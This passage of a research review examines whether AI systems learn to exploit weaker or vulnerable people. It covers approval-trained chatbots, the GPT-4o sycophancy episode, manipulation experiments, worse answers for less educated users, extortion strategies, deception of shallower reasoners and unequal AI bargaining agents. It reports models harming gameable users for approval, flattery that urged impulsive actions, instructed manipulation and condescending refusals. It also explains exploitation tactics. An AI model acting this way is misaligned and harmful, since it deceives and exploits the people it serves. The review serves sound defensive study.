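Safety training seems to explain why larger models did better as therapists. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as selective as the smallest chat models. But it's hard to predict which models will resist becoming selective. In therapy talk, three of the models began with no gap and ended with gaps of very different sizes. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either, though one, a sycophancy test, predicted it well in action advice.

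Eshuijs and colleagues also confirmed that models could please gameable users in ways other than harming them. In therapy talk and action advice, for example, replies that asked the user a question earned higher ratings. The larger models also earned high ratings in therapy talk while encouraging harmful habits much less.

The study doesn't show whether these models would single out vulnerable users who made up only 2% of all users. Their training compared five replies to the same user instead of picking the extremes from a large batch, so a harmful reply that a model almost never produces would rarely be among the five and get rewarded. The models are also much smaller and older than today's leading ones.

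### Training on approval in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

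The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

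The episode confirms that approval from real users can push a chatbot towards harmful behaviour and that ordinary tests can miss the problem. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour, which may have hurt vulnerable people most without identifying them, so the episode isn't evidence of targeting. OpenAI did find that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

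*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on approval at Meta in more detail. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on a reply, and they do so on only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions from up to ten turns of conversation, then used its predictions as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

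The chatbot became more cheerful. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may well be lonelier or more dependent than people who want help with a spreadsheet. But a uniformly warmer tone could produce the same pattern, since warmth matters more in those conversations. The live test did not measure whether the chatbot treated different people differently in the same kind of conversation.

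Even if reactions are rare, a model may still be able to learn about a minority of users. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on 100,000 replies with a Love reaction. If gameable users had left 2% of those reactions, the predictor would have had 2,000 examples from them.

Some evidence also suggests that real users reward replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for signs that the assistant might disempower the user. It reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A model used in Anthropic-style training to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. This supports the assumption that some real feedback is gameable, although some of these users may have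 wanted to hand over a decision and been content with the result.

Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This training may have contributed to the harm, but such platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

### Manipulation experiments with people

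Laboratories have begun to measure manipulation with human participants. The largest such study discussed here, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden instruction to push them toward one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as stirring up fear or guilt or inventing a deadline. In another, they gave it a similar goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

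In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. In most comparisons, though, the model changed people's minds about equally often with and without that instruction. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to adopt the model's position.

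The model had the most influence over investments, where it beat the cards on most measures, and the least over supplements. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So people's responses to the same model vary a good deal, which is one of the conditions under which a model could gain from treating people selectively. But Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to pursue its goal and did not reward it for succeeding, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would learn whom to manipulate. They leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

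Researchers could test this directly by measuring participants' susceptibility to manipulation, then having a model trained on user approval talk to all of them about the same low-stakes choice. If the model used more manipulative techniques on the susceptible participants, and they made worse choices than they did with the model before that training, this would be good evidence of selective exploitation.

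### Worse answers for weaker users

Language models often give worse answers to people who are less educated or less fluent in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

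Later studies found related gaps. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that models often answered credulous personas less accurately than sceptical ones, and personas with a basic reading level less accurately than advanced readers, though the results varied between models and sets of questions. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help, rewrote them at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 models. The models gave noticeably worse answers to the least fluent requests. They mirrored weaknesses in vocabulary and rhetoric, but not spelling mistakes.

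These users are worse off, but that alone doesn't make the behaviour exploitation, because the model may gain nothing from answering badly. For example, a model that imitates a clumsy request gives a clumsy reply without earning any extra approval. Some gaps arise because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, so it can't be withholding the answer for gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the US and only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

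Claude's refusals look even less like exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues found that refusing lowered simulated users' ratings in all three settings, and Han and colleagues note that real users rarely react positively to a refusal. A chatbot exploiting less educated people for approval would probably refuse them less often and agree with them more.

Inaccurate answers are harder to classify. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that annotators who know little about a topic give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe. Training on those ratings could teach a model to repeat misconceptions to people who seem uneducated. The model would then get higher ratings by misinforming the people least able to notice, which is much closer to selective exploitation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and biased training text could also explain their results.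 A company with users' ratings could check whether less knowledgeable people prefer false answers, and whether the gap in accuracy grows when it trains a model on their ratings.

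## Can an agent profit from how a weaker party learns and reasons?

Most of the weaknesses that poker programs exploit are fixed habits, such as folding every Queen. People who learn from experience may drop a habit that costs them money, but learning can also make them easier to exploit, because an agent that understands how someone learns can influence what they learn.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

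With the payoffs most researchers use for the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that when the game goes on for many rounds, one player can force the average scores to satisfy

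extorter's score − 1 = χ × (other player's score − 1),

whatever the other player does. Each player would earn 1 if both always defected, so the extorter takes χ times as much as the other player of anything above that. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor.

The extorter only has to remember the previous round. The table describes one of their strategies for χ = 3.

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change in the extorter's cooperation | (Extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
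|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Each entry is 1/26 of the one to its right. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, which gives the equation above.

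The other player still influences how much the two earn in total. Someone who never cooperates leaves both players with 1 a round. Someone who cooperates at random half the time averages 1.52, while the extorter averages 2.56. Someone who always cooperates averages 1.91, the most anyone can get from this extorter, while the extorter averages 3.73. If both had always cooperated, each would have earned 3.

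A player who learns by trial and error is therefore likely to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated a player who keeps making small changes that raise its own score, against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run, the learner ended up scoring about 1.59 a round and the extorter 3.94. A longer memory doesn't help the learner. However, the extorter can't set the factor very high, because that would leave the other player with almost no reason to cooperate.

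A more sophisticated player might refuse to cooperate, hoping that the extorter will offer better terms. This lowers both players' scores, and it fails if the extorter never adjusts. Press and Dyson advise an extorter to leave the strategy running against a player with no theory of mind, who doesn't consider that the extorter might change its behaviour. Against a player who does consider this, they advise the extorter to watch for resistance and perhaps lower the extortion factor. An agent that followed this advice would exploit selectively, imposing the harshest terms on the least sophisticated players.

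Extortion is a form of opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another player learns. An ordinary learning agent looks for the strategy θ that maximizes its payoff V(θ, φ), taking the other player's strategy φ as given. A shaping agent maximizes

V(θ, φ + Δφ(θ)),

where Δφ(θ) is the change that the other player's learning will make in response to θ. An early method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) looks one such step ahead. Agents can also discover extortion through ordinary reinforcement learning, as those of Weis and colleagues did.

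### People often refuse to be extorted

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against one of four programs. The students didn't know they were playing a program or how long the game would last. One program was strongly extortionate, with a factor of 3, and another was mildly extortionate, with a factor of 1.5. The other two were generous programs, which also tied the two players' scores together but let the student come out ahead.

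Both extortionate programs earned more than their opponents. The strongly extortionate one earned about 19 euro cents a round, while the students who faced it earned about 13. The strongly generous program earned more, about 24 cents, although its opponents earned about 28. Together, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

The extorters earned less because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% with generous programs, although both kinds of program offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. Against the strong extorter, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' reduced cooperation as costly punishment,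 and more than half of the students reported that a concern for equality affected their decisions.

These programs couldn't learn from being punished, because their strategies never changed. But a developer who chose among the four by their earnings would pick a generous one. People's willingness to punish can therefore protect later users, even if those who punish only lose by it.

This protection may be weaker when people know they are dealing with a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. More than half of the extortionate players ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. A customer who bargains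 repeatedly with an AI agent that identifies itself as one is probably in a situation more like that of the people in this study than that of Hilbe and colleagues' students.

People also find it harder to resist extortion when the other side has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game among people in which one member of each group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 powerful players, 13 used extortion and earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people often attempt extortion but succeed only where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

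If the extorter is also still learning, the weaker party may be able to influence it. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies that can lead an adapting extorter toward fairness. To use them, the weaker party has to hold out longer than the extorter, which is difficult for a person who needs a deal today.

### Practising on simulated people

Extortion requires a strategist who understands the game, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for ways to steer people. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent against this network, which simulated a person, and tested the agent on new people recruited online.

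| Task | People whose data trained the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the agent's target, against a baseline of 50% |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 with a selfish agent, 155 with a fair one | The selfish agent earned more, and the fair agent left a smaller gap |

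(The 70% is the average share of each person's choices.)

In the first task, people repeatedly pick the left or right square and see whether their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the agent secretly decides which squares carry a reward. It tries to make people choose one side, the target, as often as possible, but must place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the whole task. The agent learned to place rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and on the other side when they were unlikely to choose that side. People therefore saw more of the target's rewards, even though both sides had the same number. With simulated people who tended to switch sides after finding no reward, the agent put a reward on the other side just after they had tried it and found nothing.

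The agent's tactics were specific to how humans learn. It reached only 55% against a standard learning algorithm, while an agent trained against that algorithm reached 73%.

In the second task, people press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The agent controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the person doing the task. It still caused about 23% more errors by placing more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people tend to make mistakes. The agent used a fixed policy that exploited a common weakness, so it didn't single anyone out.

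The trust game is closest to a commercial relationship. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and can give any part of them to the agent. The experimenter triples this amount, and the agent decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize the two sides' total earnings, using the same model of human investors for both.

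The selfish agent began with high repayments to gain people's trust, returning up to 75% to those who had invested very little. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair agent also began by building trust, but later returned roughly enough to share the proceeds equally. For example, if someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30% of the resulting 30, leaving both sides with about 20. People invested more with the fair agent as the game went on. Since both agents practised on the same simulated investors, their different treatment of people came from the goals they were trained on.

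In the choice task and the trust game, the agents adapted to each person's history, but Dezfouli and colleagues compared only averages, so the results don't show whether less skilled people lost more. Still, the method makes selective exploitation easier to develop. A company could use records of ordinary customer behaviour to simulate customers and train an agent on them, so no real customer would see its early failed attempts. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit to detect when a system covertly uses rewards to steer people.

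### Depth of mentalising

An agent can also exploit someone by reasoning about what that person believes. Depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" an agent can represent. As in level-k reasoning, each agent models others as one step shallower than itself. But *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) starts the count at −1, for an agent that reacts to events without modelling anyone.

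In these models, an agent can't correctly represent anyone deeper than itself. Suppose a deceiver plans its moves using a complete model of its victim. To predict the deceiver, the victim would need a model of the deceiver that includes the victim's own current reasoning. The victim's reasoning would then have to contain a full copy of itself plus more. A shallow agent avoids this loop by assuming that everyone else is shallower still, so the explanations it considers don't include a deeper opponent's plan.

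This limit applies to agents that predict others by simulating their reasoning to a fixed depth. A person can sometimes add another layer of reasoning, and a network trained on data can predict a deceiver's moves without representing any layers. But adding layers takes effort, and the other side can add one too.

A repeated ultimatum game shows what a deeper agent can gain. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as proposed, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver, at depth 0, expects one of two kinds of sender:

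- A random sender makes every possible offer equally often. Refusing can't influence this sender, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.
- A threshold sender starts near zero and raises its offer after a refusal, until it would no longer profit. The receiver should refuse low offers to push it upward.

A sender at depth 1 can work this out. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make ten offers of 0.1 in a row as any other sequence of ten, so the receiver keeps its false belief, though a person might find them suspicious. The receiver accepts about 0.1 a round, whereas a random sender would have given it 0.5 on average.

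### Detecting a deception without understanding it

The receiver can still notice that its income is lower than it should be. Alon and colleagues developed a defence, the ℵ-mechanism, that relies on such mismatches. After each round, the receiver makes two checks on every kind of sender it can imagine.

The receiver checks the sender's behaviour by simulating 200 sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compressing them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same low offer stands out. The receiver checks its own income by simulating how much it would have earned from that kind of sender and checking whether its actual total is unusually low or high.

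If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it is facing someone it can't model and refuses all further offers. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a grim trigger. The receiver loses income too, but a deeper sender can simulate the receiver and predict the retaliation, so it has a reason to offer more.

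In one version, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to act at random, but it had to vary its offers and include some higher ones. It also simulated the checks and tried to stay just within their limits for as long as that was profitable.

A smaller gap didn't always leave the receiver better off. The best settings doubled the receiver's income from 0.1 to about 0.2 a round when the deceiver would accept as little as a tenth of each unit. But when the deceiver would accept no less than half, almost every setting left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the deceiver soon set off the alarm and both then earned nothing.

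The defence also punishes honest senders. In the version with the 40% reduction, the receiver's total income had to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. With a random sender, the total would fall outside that range about six times in ten at any one check, and the receiver repeats the check every round. With the strictest settings, false alarms were almost certain by the end of the game. Even with the loosest settings, the receiver's income when playing against random senders fell from 0.5 to about 0.4.

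So a victim using the defence loses at least 0.1 a round with random senders and gains about 0.1 at best with the less demanding deceiver. On these figures, the defence is worth using only if such deceivers are at least as common as random senders, unless the threat of it keeps deceivers away altogether. A victim trying to detect rare deceivers therefore has the same problem with false alarms as an exploiter trying to detect rare victims.

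A false alarm matters much less if the agent has a good policy to fall back on. Alon and colleagues' other test is a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two sets of payoffs. The row player may know which set applies, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees the results until all 12 rounds are over. The table gives the row player's winnings, which are the column player's losses.

| Game and row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
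|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a straightforward row player who expects the column player to choose at random chooses Top, because it averages 2 while Bottom averages 2/3. Playing Top therefore reveals that this is game 1, so a column player at depth 0 responds with Middle and loses nothing. A row player at depth 1 opens with Bottom. The depth-0 column player takes this as a sign of game 2, chooses Left because it would be safe there, and loses 4. A column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff and chooses Right, which wins 2 whenever the row player chooses Bottom.

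The row player is now the shallower party, and it can't use its model to explain why anyone would choose Right. With the defence, it notices the unexpected behaviour and switches to minimax, the choice with the best worst case. In game 1 this is Top, which never loses. The column player's best response is Middle, and both sides then earn 0 a round. The row player doesn't need to understand the trick. If the alarm were false, it would lose only the extra profit from bluffing.

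Alon and colleagues ran these tests on simulated agents that knew exactly how each honest type behaves. People have only a rough idea of what an honest bargaining agent or adviser would do, so they would have to either tolerate more odd behaviour or raise more false alarms. Alon and colleagues suggest having software check a language model's output for such mismatches, but this is still a proposal.

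### Learning software that acts for a user

Weaker parties may also rely on software to learn for them. Sellers and advertisers already use algorithms to adjust their prices and bids, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that many online marketplaces offer their participants such algorithms. Whether another party can manipulate this software depends on what kind of mistake it learns to avoid.

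A common standard is regret, defined as

regret = (earnings of the best single action over all rounds − the learner's earnings) / number of rounds.

The best single action is the one that would have earned the most if the learner had used it in every round, given the moves the other side made. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose expected regret approaches zero over time, whatever the other side does, which requires it to choose partly at random. The predictable rock-paper-scissors program that lost every round had a regret of 1, because playing any single sign throughout would have tied on average.

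*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a player, called the optimizer, can earn against a no-regret learner. Given mild assumptions about the game, the optimizer can earn at least about its Stackelberg value per round against any such learner. This value is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side give its best response. Many no-regret learners are "mean-based", which means that they nearly always choose the action with the best record so far. In some games where the learner has three or more actions, the optimizer can earn considerably more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner.

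The following game is an example. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's.

| Optimizer's choice | Learner chooses Left | Learner chooses Middle | Learner chooses Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, +0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Down while the learner chooses Right, but if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If the optimizer plays Down half the time or less, it earns at most 0 even when the learner chooses Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

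Now suppose the optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. During the first half, Left has the best record, and the learner builds up 50 points with it. When the optimizer switches to Down, the learner sticks with Left for about 50 more rounds, until it has lost those points. By then Middle's record is −450 because it did so badly in the first half, so the learner chooses Right for the remaining 450 rounds. The optimizer earns 2 in each, or 900 in total, which averages 0.9 a round over all 1,000 rounds.

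The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But if it had chosen Middle in the 450 rounds in which it chose Right, it would have earned 450 more. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this kind of mistake by making sure, for each of its actions, that no other action would have done noticeably better in the rounds in which it used that one. In this game, it would start choosing Middle during the second half, and the optimizer's plan would fail.

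Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that low swap regret is necessary for general protection, since for any learner without it, there is some game in which an optimizer can beat that learner by a wide margin. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the optimizer's best long-run reply to a no-swap-regret learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. Developers can use a standard method to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

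Software that bids or bargains for a user should therefore have low swap regret, at least if the other side may be more sophisticated. But this only stops the other side from earning more than the Stackelberg value, which can already be unfair to the user. Suppose the buyer and seller in the phone example trade repeatedly. If the seller commits to a price of $199, a buyer who values the phone at $200 does better by accepting than by refusing. A no-swap-regret agent would learn to pay $199, and the seller would take nearly all the gains from trade without exceeding the Stackelberg value.

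*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows how one user can gain this kind of advantage over another when both rely on no-regret software. In its example, two identical firms each tell their agent their cost per unit, and the agents repeatedly choose how much to sell. If both firms tell the truth, they earn the same amount, say $100 each. If one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The liar then earns $112.50 and the honest firm $56.25. The $112.50 equals the liar's Stackelberg value, so the honest firm would lose the same amount with a no-swap-regret agent. If both firms understate their costs as far as is profitable, each earns $72.

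The honest firm's agent can't retaliate, because it doesn't account for how its actions influence the other side. Kolumbus and Nisan write that regret-minimizing agents have no "theory of mind", so they never try to punish or reward anyone. This also makes them immune to Press and Dyson's extorter. Because defecting always earns more in any single round, a no-regret learner ends up defecting almost every time. This gives the extorter nothing, but the learner earns only 1 a round instead of the 3 it could have earned through mutual cooperation. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent can guarantee its own Stackelberg value by not using a no-swap-regret algorithm itself, so a sophisticated user often has a reason to choose different software.

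The guarantees also need many rounds to be useful. Hartline gives a bound on the regret of a standard algorithm. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.07 per round after 1,000 rounds but 0.66 after ten. An advertiser that bids thousands of times a day would soon benefit from the guarantee, but someone buying a single phone would get almost no protection.

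## What happens when a stronger AI agent bargains with a weaker party?

A stronger AI agent usually gets better prices than a weaker one, and the people who get the worse prices may not notice. The stronger agent may bargain equally well against everybody, or it may recognise weak counterparts and push them harder, which would be selective exploitation. Most experiments measure prices and don't distinguish between these explanations.

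### A market where agents did the trading

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran for 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with instructions from that interview and a $100 budget then traded on the employee's behalf. Employees couldn't step in once trading had started, and they had to exchange the goods afterwards.

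Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The employees didn't learn which one, or how the markets differed, until they had filled in a survey. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

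Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets. It estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. By these estimates, an item would sell for $5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Opus users in the mixed markets also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

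Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of having a weaker buyer in the like-for-like comparison. Opus may have pushed harder against Haiku, which would be tailoring. But the two averages may also cover different items, and Anthropic warns that the agents' choice of deals wasn't random. Its estimate adds an effect for the seller's model to an effect for the buyer's model, with no separate term for a strong seller facing a weak buyer, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

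One of Anthropic's examples seems to show only a capability gap. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby for $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The listing prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, and the agents set them before any buyer replied, so they can't have been responding to a weak buyer.

The employees barely noticed the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's deals 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. This is understandable, since people also care which items they end up with, and some items, such as a secondhand plush dog, have no obvious market price.

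Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who did so. Tougher instructions may therefore not make up for having a weaker agent. However, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and found that how patient the prompt told an agent to be had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gains. They also found that a model's maker was a better predictor of which side would come out ahead than its capability rank, so a generally stronger model isn't always the stronger bargainer.

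### Unequal agents in consumer bargaining

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and replaced it on one side with a weaker model. The table covers the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

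| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak buyers paid prices 1–2% higher, and weak sellers received prices 7–14% lower. A seller's profit falls by a larger share than the price does, because the wholesale cost stays the same.

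Most of the sellers' loss seems to come from their own poor bargaining. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers among the nine models got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, so a strong buyer did not need to identify GPT-3.5 as weak to get its discount.

Weak agents also harmed their users largely through their own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget about 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were on average almost nine points smaller than those of buyers with the lowest budgets.

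In a pattern closer to tailoring, some sellers asked early on what the buyer could spend. Many buyers told them, despite instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The sellers then made offers close to that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. The price depended on what the seller had learned about that buyer, so buyers who disclosed their budget too easily could pay more. But a seller can use this tactic on every buyer without judging how skilled any of them are. Zhu and colleagues found the pattern by reading a sample of conversations, so its frequency is unknown.

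A seller can charge weak bargainers more without learning anything about them in advance. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers open far above their cost and come down over several rounds, so buyers pay different prices depending on how much they resist. Suppose a seller offers every buyer a phone for $195 and takes off $10 after each refusal. A buyer who refuses once pays $185, and one who refuses five times pays $145.

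### When the seller knows the buyer's limits

A better comparison keeps both models and the goods the same, and changes only what the seller knows. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with a supplier and a purchaser who bargain for up to ten rounds. The supplier knows its cost c, and the purchaser knows the most it would pay, m. If they agree on a price p, the supplier's share of the gains is

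I = (p − c) / (m − c).

The supplier had one of four levels of information about the purchaser: nothing, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that it was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or that confirmation plus the maximum price m. Huang and colleagues ran the experiment with c = 40 and m = 120, and again with c = 70 and m = 150.

In both versions, the supplier got its largest share when it knew the purchaser's maximum: 0.56 in the first and 0.68 in the second. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an even split. Knowing less than the maximum didn't reliably help. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first version and raised it in the second. With confirmed urgency, the two sides almost never reached agreement in the second version, so the supplier got almost nothing.

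This experiment suggests that the supplier tailored its bargaining to the purchaser, because only the supplier's information about the purchaser changed. The evidence is weak, though, because Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The supplier also learned about the purchaser's situation rather than its skill. Even an experienced purchaser can be in a hurry, and would probably do worse if its budget leaked.

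### Agents that don't use what they know

In other experiments, agents failed to profit from such knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own priorities, and in some negotiations one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A skilled negotiator would use such a list to give way on terms that matter little to itself and demand something valuable in return.

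The agents understood the lists, and their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer benefited. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal contract), the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's fall could be due to chance, but the seller showed no gain. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

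The sellers tailored their offers in the buyer's favour, tending to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. The resulting contracts were no more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach a deal.

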